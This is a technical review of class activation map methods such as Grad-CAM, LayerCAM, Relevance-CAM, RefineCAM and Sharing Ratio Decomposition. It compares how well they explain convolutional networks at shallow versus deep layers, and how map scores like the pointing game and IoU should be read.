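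*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) avoids this problem by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels. In the example, this gives 2 for the cat and −2 for the dog. The paper proves that these maps reflect the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. The proof covers maps computed at the last convolutional layer, where the score is a linear function of the activations, but not at shallow layers.

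### Noisy gradients

To reach a shallow layer, the gradient has to pass back through many ReLUs, and each one blocks it if the unit is off. A slight change in the image switches some units on or off, and every switch changes the gradient abruptly. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analysed how quickly these changes add up. In a plain network with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs is

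$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit and the output. At ten layers from the output it is below 0.001, and the gradients resemble white noise. With shortcut connections and batch normalisation, the correlation falls much more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

If this also happens in trained networks, Grad-CAM's weights for a shallow layer depend largely on irrelevant details of the image. In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues illustrate this by applying ResNet-50 to a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. At stage 4, a few channels get most of the weight, and the top three all highlight the fish. At stage 3, the weights look flat and noisy, and even the channel with the largest weight misses the fish.

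One photograph can't show how much of the damage comes from noise, and noise may not be the whole explanation. Balduzzi's team derived the formulas for untrained, fully connected networks and expected the problem to shrink during training, although they also observed it in convolutional networks on real data. By their account, ResNets should be affected least, yet Grad-CAM also fails in the shallow stages of ResNets.

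Methods without gradients also get worse in shallow layers. Score-CAM multiplies the image by one activation map at a time, runs the result through the network, and uses the class score as that channel's weight. Lee and colleagues suspect that its shallow maps deteriorate because it tests each channel separately, although the channels work together. In their test, Score-CAM also took about 17 seconds per map, compared with 0.03 seconds for Relevance-CAM.

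In 2026, Eshghi and colleagues still count noise in shallow layers among the weaknesses of gradient-based maps.

### LayerCAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, keep the gradients but drop the averaging. Their aim was to get usable maps from different layers, so that the shallow ones could add detail to the coarse map from the last layer. Every position gets its own weight, which is the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

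$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the 2 by 2 example, the weights are 2 for the cat and 0 everywhere else, so the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The cat stays and the dog disappears. LayerCAM needs the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM, so it costs almost nothing extra.

Because LayerCAM drops negative gradients, evidence against the class can no longer cancel evidence for it. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 1 at some position, with gradients of 2 and −3. Their contributions add up to −1, which is evidence against the class, but LayerCAM gives the position a value of 2. Its maps therefore show where at least one channel supports the class, even if the channels together count against it.

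The same property probably explains why LayerCAM's shallow-layer maps look grainy. If the gradients contain random noise, roughly half of it is positive, and LayerCAM keeps that half wherever a channel is active, including in the background.

### Relevance-CAM

Relevance-CAM makes the opposite change. It keeps one weight per channel but replaces the gradients with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Concept Relevance Propagation also uses to pass a class score back through the network. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, unit $i$ in the layer below receives

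$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ if that weight is positive, and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore gets relevance in proportion to how much it helped activate the units above it.

Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 1, 4 and −1. The positive products of activation and weight are 2 and 4, so the inputs receive 2, 4 and 0, which add up to the unit's relevance. The gradient of the unit with respect to its inputs would be 1, 4 and −1 whatever their activations.

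The rule also reduces the sudden jumps that make gradients noisy. A unit that is barely active contributes little to the layers above, so it has little relevance to pass down. If a small change in the image switches it off, the attribution map hardly changes.

Plain relevance maps often look much the same whichever class is being explained. Lee and colleagues therefore start from a contrast between classes. They give the target class its own score as its starting relevance and divide the negative of that score equally among the other $N-1$ classes. For a score of 15 and 1,000 classes, each of the others starts at about −0.015. Features that support all classes equally then tend to cancel out.

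The relevance at the chosen layer has a value for every channel and position. Relevance-CAM adds up the values within each channel and uses the total as the channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} R^k_{ij}, \qquad L^c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k$$

Like Grad-CAM, Relevance-CAM can't separate two objects that activate the same channel. If the fur channel had a relevance of 3 at the cat and −1 at the dog, its weight would be their sum, 2, and it would highlight both animals equally. Relevance-CAM can only improve on Grad-CAM by weighting the channels better.

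### Comparing the maps at different depths

Lee and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, using only those that the network classified correctly. For each map, they kept the half of the pixels with the highest values, masked the rest, and recorded how the probability of the class changed. Average Drop is the mean relative fall:

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

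$Y_i$ is the probability for the original image, $O_i$ is the probability for the masked one, and $N$ is the number of images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25%, and a rise counts as zero. Lower values are better, although part of the drop may occur because masked images look unlike anything in the training set.

| Average Drop | ResNet-50, layer 2 | ResNet-50, layer 4 | VGG16, layer 23 | VGG16, layer 43 |
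|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 23.13 | 85.43 | 23.15 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.15 | 22.03 | 86.77 | 22.98 |
| Score-CAM | 56.59 | 21.89 | 76.11 | 21.22 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.02 | 21.53 | 72.25 | 22.42 |

The ResNet layers in the table are the ends of stages 2 and 4. In VGG16, layers 23 and 43 are the third and fifth max-pooling layers, whose outputs have the same grid sizes as those stages, 28 by 28 and 7 by 7. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently.

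At the last layer, the four methods are within two points of each other in both networks, so the choice of method hardly matters there on this measure. The gap is much larger at layer 2 of ResNet-50, where keeping only the half of the image that Grad-CAM scores highest lowers the class probability by three quarters on average, compared with 39% for Relevance-CAM. Overlap with boxes around the objects shows a similar pattern. All four methods have an IoU of 0.34 at stage 4, but at stage 1 Grad-CAM falls to 0.12 and Relevance-CAM only to 0.30.

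Much of Grad-CAM's failure in the shallow stages of ResNet-50 therefore comes from the method itself. Lee and colleagues go further and describe Relevance-CAM's remaining gap between layers 2 and 4 as not large. That seems to understate the gap, since the Average Drop at one layer (39) is nearly twice that at the other (21.5).

In VGG16, no method produced a good map at layer 23. Lee and colleagues conclude that the intermediate layers of VGG16 are too poor at extracting class-specific features. The layer is at a disadvantage compared with stage 2 of ResNet-50, with 256 channels instead of 512 and a theoretical receptive field of 44 pixels instead of 91.

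However, a later experiment on the same network casts doubt on their conclusion. Qiu and colleagues also measured Average Drop on 2,000 ImageNet images and kept half the pixels, but blurred the rest. They also tested layers 13 and 33, the second and fourth max-pooling layers.

| Average Drop in VGG16 | Layer 13 (56 × 56) | Layer 23 (28 × 28) | Layer 33 (14 × 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 83.80 | 72.89 | 44.53 |
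| Score-CAM | 57.06 | 51.24 | 32.63 |
| LayerCAM | 30.76 | 27.32 | 24.25 |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 19.65 | 19.55 | 18.69 |

Grad-CAM scores 72.89 at layer 23 here and 85.43 in the other experiment, so numbers from the two tables aren't directly comparable. Within this table, LayerCAM beats Grad-CAM by more than 45 points at layer 23. Both methods use the same activations and gradients, so the gap has to come from Grad-CAM's averaging and LayerCAM's removal of negative gradients. LayerCAM could hardly do so well if the gradients at that layer were mostly noise. For VGG16, averaging looks like a bigger problem than noisy gradients, and a poor Grad-CAM or Relevance-CAM map is weak evidence that the layer lacks useful features.

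The last row shows Qiu and colleagues' own method. It computes the weighted activation maps at the last convolutional layer, keeps a separate value for each position, and passes these values back to the chosen layer using the same relevance rule. Its Average Drop rises by only one point between layers 33 and 13.

### What a good shallow map proves

FG-Grad-CAM's steady results show that a map can be good at a shallow layer even if that layer doesn't distinguish any classes. All the values in the map come from the last convolutional layer, and the layers below only determine how to spread them over a finer grid. LayerCAM has a milder version of this problem. Its weights vary between positions and come from gradients that have passed through every later layer, so they can carry information about where the object is.

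Lee and colleagues argue, with some justification, that Relevance-CAM is different. It uses one weight per channel, so the later layers can't directly brighten one part of a channel's map and darken another, and the spatial pattern has to come from the shallow layer's own activation maps. They argue that if that layer extracted only general features such as edges or textures, no channel would single out objects of one class, and no choice of weights could produce a class-specific map. Yet in a picture of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM highlights mostly the zebra for one class and the elephant for the other, even at stage 1 of ResNet-50. They conclude that shallow layers extract class-specific information.

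The experiment shows that some shallow channels respond differently to the two animals, since otherwise no choice of weights could separate them. But textures are enough to produce that difference. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to smooth grey surfaces. Relevance for "zebra" would go to the stripes channel and relevance for "elephant" to the grey one, so each map would highlight the right animal. Neither channel is specific to a class, since the first would also respond to a striped shirt and the second to a concrete wall. The connection between stripes and zebras could be entirely in the later layers, which determine the weights.

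Texture is also the more likely explanation at stage 1, because the 35-pixel receptive field is too small to cover a zebra's shape unless the zebra is tiny in the image.

Relevance-CAM also computes new weights for every image, so the weights can reflect differences that hold only in that image. For example, a brown dog on a green lawn stands out in any channel that responds more to brown than to green. The resulting map would outline the dog neatly, although the same channel would miss a black dog and respond to a brown sofa.

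One of Lee and colleagues' examples fits this reading. In a photograph of a magpie next to a bar, the maps from stages 3 and 4 highlight only the bird. The bar starts to appear at stage 2, and both are clearly visible at stage 1. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shallow layer treats them as one class because magpies in ImageNet often sit on branches. A simpler explanation is that both activate channels for dark, elongated shapes or strong edges, and only deeper layers separate the two.

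The randomisation check, which replaced the network's weights with random ones from the output downwards, also destroyed the map at stage 2. This result confirms that the map depends on the trained network, but it can't show that the class information is in stage 2, because the channel weights depend on all the later stages.

It is still plausible that shallow layers have class-specific features, since people described 22 units in AlexNet's second layer as responding to objects. But Relevance-CAM can't distinguish a layer with zebra features from a layer with stripe features that later layers use to recognise zebras.

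A simple first check would be to apply the channel weights from one photograph of a zebra to another. If they locate the second zebra about as well as the weights computed from that photograph, the good maps don't depend on computing weights separately for each picture. The check wouldn't show whether the maps locate zebras or only stripes, because both photographs contain both.

A test of whether stage 2 itself contains class-specific information has to use that layer alone. One would train a translation-invariant, segmentation-based probe for "zebra" at stage 2, using photographs in which people have outlined the zebras, then freeze its channel weights and apply them to new photographs without gradients or relevance from later layers. The new photographs should include zebras as well as pedestrian crossings, striped shirts and tigers. If the frozen weights respond to the zebras but not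 to the other stripes, stage 2 contains information specific to the class. A response to every striped surface would mean that stage 2 supplies the texture and later layers supply the class.

Even with a negative result, stage 2 might encode zebras in a way that a weighted sum of channels can't extract. The result would still count against the argument from Relevance-CAM, since that method also uses only weighted sums. The test would need many classes, including some without a distinctive texture or colour, because the result may well differ between zebras and coffee mugs.

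## Combining shallow and deep layers in one map

A shallow layer's fine grid is useful even if the layer can't distinguish a zebra from a striped shirt, because a deeper layer can identify the class. One way to combine shallow and deep layers is to merge their finished maps, and another is to trace the deep layer's feature vectors back to the pixels they came from. A more drastic option is to build a network in which each channel keeps its meaning from the first layer to the last. All three methods can produce a sharp, class-specific map, but they differ in how much the map reveals about the shallow layers.

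### Adding maps

The simplest way to merge maps is to resize each one to the size of the image and add them up. Dong and colleagues tried this with Grad-CAM on VGG16, but the sum of the maps from all five stages matched object outlines less well than the last stage's map alone. Shallow Grad-CAM maps highlight a lot of background, which remains in the sum.

They then removed noise before adding the layers' maps together. Their method, LTGrad-CAM, discards all negative gradients and, optionally, the smallest positive ones in each channel, on the assumption that larger gradients belong to more important features. It then averages the remaining gradients into one weight per channel, as Grad-CAM does. The table shows the mean IoU with the outlines.

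| Mean IoU (%) | Last stage | Sum of five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.3 | 21.6 |
| LTGrad-CAM, positive gradients only | 26.2 | 26.9 |
| LTGrad-CAM, smallest 20% of positive gradients also removed | – | 28.3 |
| LayerCAM | 26.1 | 30.8 |

LayerCAM, which weights every position separately, gains most from the extra stages, but separate weights aren't always better. The ranking changed on photographs of industrial surfaces with small defects, where LTGrad-CAM reached 35.4% and the summed LayerCAM maps reached 28.9%.

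Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, tested more directly whether the benefit of adding layers depends on the type of weight. Their method arranges a layer's gradients in a matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and keeps only the one to three strongest patterns. This reduces clutter while still giving each channel a separate weight at every position. They averaged the map from the last layer with one from a layer whose grid is about four times finer in each direction. As a control, they did the same with a method that uses one weight per channel. The table shows how often the map's highest point fell inside the target.

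| Highest point inside the target (%) | Brain tumours | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per channel, last layer | 20.5 | 90.0 |
| One weight per channel, two layers | 18.7 | 90.5 |
| Separate weights, last layer | 25.8 | 91.2 |
| Separate weights, two layers | 43.3 | 94.7 |

The control may be at a slight disadvantage because the team chose the layers and their proportions to suit its own method, but the gap for tumours is large.

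The tumours benefit more because they are small. The peak of a stretched map lies at the centre of a grid cell. A target smaller than a cell can fall between two centres, where no choice of weights can put the peak. On a grid of $H$ by $W$, a target that takes up a share $\rho$ of the image covers $\rho HW$ cells. At 1% of the image, that is half a cell on a 7 by 7 grid and almost eight cells on a 28 by 28 grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target needs to cover about four cells, two in each direction. Among the everyday objects, the second layer added 21 percentage points for those covering less than 5% of the image and one point for those covering more than 35%.

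This mainly improves the location of the map's peak, but the overlap between the map and the boxes around everyday objects fell from 29.0% to 26.1%.

Some methods also adjust how much each layer counts. In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) add Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers, weighting each layer by its average channel weight and capping the largest layer weights so that a few layers can't dominate. A user can lower the cap to give shallow layers more influence. With DenseNet121, the IoU was 46.8%, compared with 39.0% for Grad-CAM at the last layer. But for each image, they chose the best of eleven settings by comparing the results with the correct outline. The 46.8% is therefore what a user could achieve by always choosing the best setting, which requires already knowing where the object is.

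### Using shallow layers only for boundaries

*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) treats identifying the class and locating its edges as separate problems. It first sums the positive gradients from several layers without multiplying them by the activations. It then groups the image's feature vectors into ten clusters, which divide the image into regions of similar appearance, and replaces each value in the summed map with the average over its region. It repeats this averaging with the clusters from successive layers, from deep to shallow.

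On the same 20 object classes, but with a different network, the original CAM had a mean IoU of 46.5%. The summed gradients reached 54.1%, and averaging them over regions raised this to 60.1%. The regions are the same for every class, so averaging can spread the class information already in the gradients but can't add any.

The shallowest layer contributed very little to the improvement, despite its sharp edges. Averaging over its regions alone left the score at 54.1%, and adding them to the regions from the three deeper blocks raised it only from 59.8% to 60.1%. The regions from the middle of the network helped more, perhaps because they follow whole objects better than the shallowest regions, which also separate patches within an object.

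### Multiplying maps

RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues propose, multiplies the maps instead. It takes a shallow layer $l$ and all the chosen layers deeper than it, scales their maps to values between 0 and 1, stretches them to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L^c_{l,\mathrm{Refine}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}$$

The result is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The maps themselves can come from any method in the CAM family.

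Consider a pixel at the tip of a dog's tail. Suppose its value is 0.9 at stage 2 and 0.6 at stage 3, but 0 at stage 4, because the deep map highlights only the dog's head. The average of the three maps is 0.5, so the tail remains visible. The product is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0 = 0, and no later rescaling can bring the tail back. Two other pixels show why one might accept this loss:

| Pixel | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average | Product |
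|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.504 |
| Edge of a fence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.027 |
| Tip of the tail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The fence has more than half the value of the head in the average, but only about a twentieth in the product. Multiplication therefore removes background that only the shallow map highlights, but it just as readily removes parts of the object that any single layer misses. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM can't recover regions that the original maps omit.

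The gap can also be in a shallow map. If stage 2 responds mainly to edges, its map may be near zero on the dog's smooth flank. The product will then be near zero there too, even if stage 4 highlights the whole animal.

Before rescaling, the product of the maps can't exceed the deepest map at any pixel. The deepest map therefore works as a mask, and all the class information could come from it. Within the area it highlights, the shallow maps only have to add detail, and a fence post in front of a dog's head may look as important as the head. This means a sharp RefineCAM map is no evidence that the shallow layer recognises dogs.

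Domeniconi and colleagues compared the product with two other ways of combining maps, but not with a plain sum. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already compared a product with a sum in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They combined features from the last stages of ResNet-50 and drew a box around the highlighted area in photographs of 200 species of bird. With the last stage alone, the box overlapped the correct one by more than half in 55.8% of images. Adding features from all four stages gave 55.1%. Multiplying them gave 84.0%, and multiplying only the last three gave 88.3%.

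These numbers don't carry over to RefineCAM, because Wei and colleagues trained their network with the product built in. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are the features of three layers at one position, the derivative with respect to $X$ is 1 for the sum $X + Y + Z$ and $YZ$ for the product $XYZ$. With a product, the shallow layer therefore receives a training signal mainly at positions where the deeper layers are active, and it can learn to highlight the same object. RefineCAM is applied to an ordinary network, whose training does nothing to make its layers highlight the same object.

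### RefineCAM's gains and losses

Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images, with three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, Swin-Tiny. They applied five attribution methods at the shallowest stage, with and without the refinement. They scored the maps with their own measure, ARCC (higher is better), which combines a pixel-removal test with stability and compactness.

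| ARCC, original → refined | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | .22 → .27 | .37 → .51 | .47 → .65 | .15 → .07 |
| LayerCAM | .28 → .29 | .52 → .55 | .58 → .64 | .30 → .27 |
| ScoreCAM | .24 → .29 | .37 → .54 | .34 → .35 | .41 → .50 |
| ShapleyCAM | .44 → .49 | .42 → .57 | .42 → .48 | .28 → .09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | .42 → .37 | .51 → .44 | .39 → .36 | .28 → .19 |

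The score rises in 13 of the 20 cases and falls in seven. In the convolutional networks, every method improves except Guided Grad-CAM, which gets worse in all of them. This is probably because Guided Grad-CAM already multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a very sparse map of pixel gradients, so multiplying several such maps leaves almost nothing. In Swin-Tiny, only ScoreCAM improves, and GradCAM++'s already low score falls by about half.

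Scores vary between images with a standard deviation of around 0.3, so the two gains of 0.01 may be noise. LayerCAM improves less than GradCAM++ in all three convolutional networks, which makes sense because its shallow maps were already better. In VGG11, no refined map scores as high as DeepLift, which works directly on the pixels and scores 0.54.

Part of RefineCAM's gain may be built into the score. ARCC is higher for compact maps, and multiplying maps with values between 0 and 1 makes the result more compact, whether or not it highlights the right pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues show that the size of the values alone can strongly affect this score. They raised every value in a GradCAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which brightens the faint areas but keeps the pixels in the same order. The pixel-removal score depends only on that order, so it stayed at 0.71, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.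 Multiplication tends to do the opposite, dimming faint areas and raising ARCC.

Their comparison of ways to combine maps supports the same conclusion. One alternative to the plain product was the geometric mean, which is the $N$th root of the product of $N$ maps. Taking a root doesn't change the ranking of pixels, so both versions must do equally well in the pixel-removal test. Yet the plain product scored higher overall for four of the five methods, for example .63 against .57 for GradCAM++. The team suggests that multiplication filters noise more effectively, but the difference between these two versions can only come from compactness and stability.

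This doesn't make the whole gain over the original shallow maps an artefact, because multiplying by deeper maps changes the order of the pixels. The losses show that a more compact map doesn't automatically score higher. Reporting the pixel-removal score for each row of the table would show how much of the gain comes from choosing better pixels.

### Tracing feature vectors back to pixels

Merging maps requires a usable map at every layer. Sharing Ratio Decomposition (Han et al.) avoids this requirement by computing class scores only at the last convolutional layer, then finding the pixels that produced each feature vector there.

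Before the ReLU, a feature vector $v_j$ is a sum of contributions $\hat v_{i\to j}$ from the positions $i$ in the previous layer that lie in its receptive field. Each position's share, called the sharing ratio, depends on how far its contribution points in the direction of the total:

$$\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\hat v_{i\to j}\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

The shares for one vector add up to 1, but a contribution that points away from the total has a negative share. If two positions contribute (3, 0) and (0, −4), the total is (3, −4), its squared length is 25, and the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64.

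The ReLU then turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), so a method that follows only active units would give all the credit to the first position. Han and colleagues measure the shares before the ReLU because inactive units also mattered in their experiment with blank images.

A drawback of this choice is that the shares depend partly on differences that the ReLU removes before they reach later layers. For example, if the second contribution were (0, −0.1), the output after the ReLU would still be (3, 0), but the second position's share would fall from 0.64 to about 0.001.

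To get from one layer to the pixels, the method applies the shares repeatedly. Let $E_j$ be the map of pixels that produced vector $j$, which is Han and colleagues' version of its effective receptive field. For an input pixel, $E$ is just that pixel. For every later layer,

$$E_j = \sum_i \mu_{i\to j}\,E_i$$

If a pixel has a share of 0.5 in one intermediate vector and 0.2 in another, and those vectors have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 in a deep vector, the pixel's share in the deep vector is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38. One can also pass relevance backwards from the output through the same shares. Han and colleagues prove that both directions give the same map, since both multiply the shares along each path between a pixel and the last layer, then add up the results.

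The class enters only in the final step:

$$\phi_c = \sum_i \mu_{i\to c}\,E_i$$

The weight $\mu_{i\to c}$ is essentially the Grad-CAM value at position $i$ of the last layer, minus the average of that value over all classes, with negative results set to zero. In ResNet-50, the maps for "cat" and "dog" therefore combine the same 49 pixel maps with different weights. If a cat's ear and a dog's nose both contribute to one deep feature vector, no choice of weights can separate them within its pixel map. The fine detail shows which pixels produced the vector, but the evidence for the class is only as precise as the 7 by 7 grid.

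FG-CAM, the general form of Qiu and colleagues' FG-Grad-CAM, can do better when two animals share a cell, because it passes down a separate value for every channel. If one channel at that position supports "cat" and another counts against it, FG-CAM passes positive values to the pixels that activated the first channel and negative values to those that activated the second. The map can then give the cat higher values than the other animal within that cell, if the two channels depend on different pixels.

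FG-Grad-CAM's scores on a second measure are as steady across layers as its Average Drop. Qiu and colleagues restored pixels to a blurred image in order of importance and removed them from the original in the same order. They then subtracted the average class probability during removal from the average during restoration. The difference was 0.51 at the fourth max-pooling layer of VGG16, 0.49 at the second and 0.52 at the pixel level.

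Raw pixels contain no learned features, so the last result confirms that a good FG-CAM map does not show that the layer where it is drawn contains class information. Sharing Ratio Decomposition has the same limitation.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a version that removes noise at the last layer by keeping only the strongest 10% of the patterns in its weighted activations. At the fourth pooling layer, this raised the share of the map inside the box around the object from 51% to 67%. But the difference between the scores for restoring and removing pixels, one measure of how well the map reflects the network's decision, fell slightly from 0.51 to 0.49.

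### A network whose channels keep their order

In an ordinary network, a convolution can mix its input channels freely, so channel 7 in one layer has no particular connection to channel 7 in the next. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) introduces the Feature-Align CNN, which is designed to prevent this reshuffling. It reserves a fixed group of channels for each class and keeps the groups in the same order through all 24 layers. For 100 classes, it has 600 channels, or six per class.

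The last step has no learned weights. The network scores each class by averaging its six activation maps over all positions, then divides each score by the sum of all the class scores. Farvardin and Chapman prove that averaging the six maps, without averaging over positions, gives the Grad-CAM map for the class. Every activation in the six maps has the same effect on the score before the division, and activations in other classes' maps have none. Grad-CAM therefore gives the six channels the same positive weight and all the others zero, so its map equals their average apart from a constant factor. One forward pass produces the maps for all classes.

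The proof uses only this last step, so it would hold even if the earlier layers shuffled their channels. Perfect agreement with Grad-CAM at the last layer follows from the design, so it doesn't show that the maps match what people would call a stork.

To keep the channels in order before that point, the network limits how much each layer can change them. Layer $L$ computes

$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big)$$

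where $F$ is the layer's convolutional block. The function tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, so a block can't overwhelm the features it receives, as it can with an ordinary shortcut connection. Multiplying both sides by $L$ gives

$$L\,X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((L-1)X_{L-1} + \tanh(F(X_{L-1}))\big)$$

so $L\,X_L$ differs from $(L-1)X_{L-1}$ by at most 1. If we divide by the total number of layers, the rescaled maps change by at most 1/24 from one layer to the next. Farvardin and Chapman prove that this limit also holds across the pooling steps, once all the maps are pooled to the same size.

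The limit makes the maps change gradually, but it doesn't guarantee that the early ones make sense. A rescaled value can still change by half of the full range (12/24) over the last twelve layers, so a position with the highest possible value at layer 12 could drop to zero by layer 24.

Whether the early maps are meaningful must therefore be tested by experiment, and so far the evidence consists of examples. In a photograph of a stork, the early maps partly highlight the grass. This fades after layer 9, and from layer 12 the maps agree closely with Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a shipping crate with a rubbish bin nearby, some similarity is visible from layer 9, but the correlation becomes strong only at layer 21. Farvardin and Chapman conclude that some classes need more depth than others. That is plausible, but separating the difficulty of the class from the difficulty of the picture would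 require many images per class. Disagreement in early layers is also hard to interpret because Grad-CAM itself is unreliable there.

Unlike with the other approaches, a good intermediate map here is evidence about the layer it comes from. The map at layer 12 is a plain average of activations, with no gradients or relevance from later layers, so if it highlights the stork, the first twelve layers must have located it. However, they may have detected only "large object in front of grass", and testing that would require photographs of other large objects on grass. The conclusion would also apply only to this kind of network, whose training encourages early channels to correspond to classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 may build up the same information differently or at a different depth.

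The design reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. On 100 ImageNet classes, the network classified 81.8% of images correctly, compared with 77.7% for a ResNet-18 trained with the same basic settings and 83.4% for one trained with the better settings normally used. When Farvardin and Chapman removed the most important pixels according to each map, the maps from layer 24 did better than those from layer 18. The maps can't show evidence against a class, because all activations are zero or positive. The number of channels needed may be a bigger obstacle. Keeping six per class in a fixed order for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 6,000 channels in every layer, while the first stage of ResNet-50 outputs 256.

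## Scoring a map against object and part masks

A program can score any attribution map against an outline that people have drawn around an object in a photograph. The usual scores measure different properties of the map, and some depend on the size of its grid as well as on where the attribution lies. This complicates comparisons between shallow and deep layers, which differ in grid size as well as in features.

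### Three scores on one small map

The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), counts a hit when a map's highest point lies on an object of the class. The score is the share of hits, so the rest of the map does not affect it. The paper also counts points up to 15 pixels outside the object as hits, because some of the maps it compared were only 7 cells wide.

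Attribution localisation uses the whole map. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, divide the positive attribution inside the object's area $M$ by all the positive attribution in the image:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in M}\max(a_i,0)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,0)}$$

This score is high when a map stays off the background, even if the map covers little of the object. A map that highlights only one whisker of a cat gets a perfect score.

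Intersection over union (IoU), which Network Dissection uses to score units, can also score an attribution map by comparing the mask with the map's cells above some threshold. The score is high only if those cells cover most of the mask.

Take a map of 4 by 4 cells whose values add up to 1, with a mask over the four cells at the top left:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.16&\varepsilon&\varepsilon\\0.14&0.12&\varepsilon&\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon&\varepsilon&0.20&\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon&\varepsilon&\varepsilon&\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}$$

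The eleven cells marked $\varepsilon$ share the remaining 0.20, about 0.018 each.

| Score | This map | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution localisation | 0.60 | 0.25 for a uniform map |
| Pointing game | miss | 0.25 for a random cell |
| IoU of the top four cells | 3/5 | about 0.16 for four random cells |

The map puts well over twice as much attribution on the object as a uniform map would, but it fails the pointing game because its highest-valued cell is outside the mask. The top four cells are that cell and three of the four in the mask, so the intersection is 3, the union is 5, and the IoU is 3/5. The IoU rises to 4/5 with the top five cells and falls to 0 with only the top cell. IoU results therefore need a threshold that was fixed in advance or chosen on other images.

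The 15-pixel margin also raises the chance level of the pointing game. In an image 224 pixels wide, a square object that covers a quarter of the area is 112 pixels wide. The margin widens the target to 142 pixels, so a random point hits it about 40% of the time instead of 25%. For an object 32 pixels wide, the chance level rises from 2% to over 7%.

The scores can rank two methods in opposite order. The 2016 paper devised the pointing game for Excitation Backprop, which has a contrastive version that subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object, this subtraction raised GoogLeNet's pointing accuracy from 79.3% to 85.1%. In a second test, the tightest box around the highlighted area had to overlap the correct box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The contrastive version failed this test on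 57.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. Contrastive maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which helps with pointing but makes the box too small.

### Results on ImageNet-S50

Kim and colleagues compare 14 attribution methods on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 validation images with object masks in 50 classes. Their 2026 figures are the same ones Han and colleagues published in 2024. The table shows some of these results, including those for three versions of the team's own method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which traces deep feature vectors back to pixels. Fidelity doesn't use masks. It is the correlation between the attribution of random sets of 200 pixels and the fall in the class score when those pixels are blacked out.

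| Method and grid | VGG16: pointing | VGG16: attribution localisation | VGG16: fidelity | ResNet-50: pointing | ResNet-50: attribution localisation | ResNet-50: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 7 × 7 | .945 | .431 | .175 | .946 | .424 | .128 |
| Score-CAM, 7 × 7 | .937 | .582 | .167 | .916 | .381 | .123 |
| LayerCAM, 7 × 7 | .869 | .425 | .175 | .934 | .411 | .128 |
| LayerCAM, 28 × 28 | .865 | .435 | .199 | .941 | .423 | .135 |
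| Guided Backprop, 224 × 224 | .892 | .480 | .022 | .871 | .498 | .022 |
| SRD, 7 × 7 | .945 | .424 | .179 | .946 | .544 | .130 |
| SRD, 28 × 28 | .948 | .566 | .206 | .952 | .579 | .142 |
| SRD, 224 × 224 | .925 | .561 | .069 | .953 | .576 | .082 |

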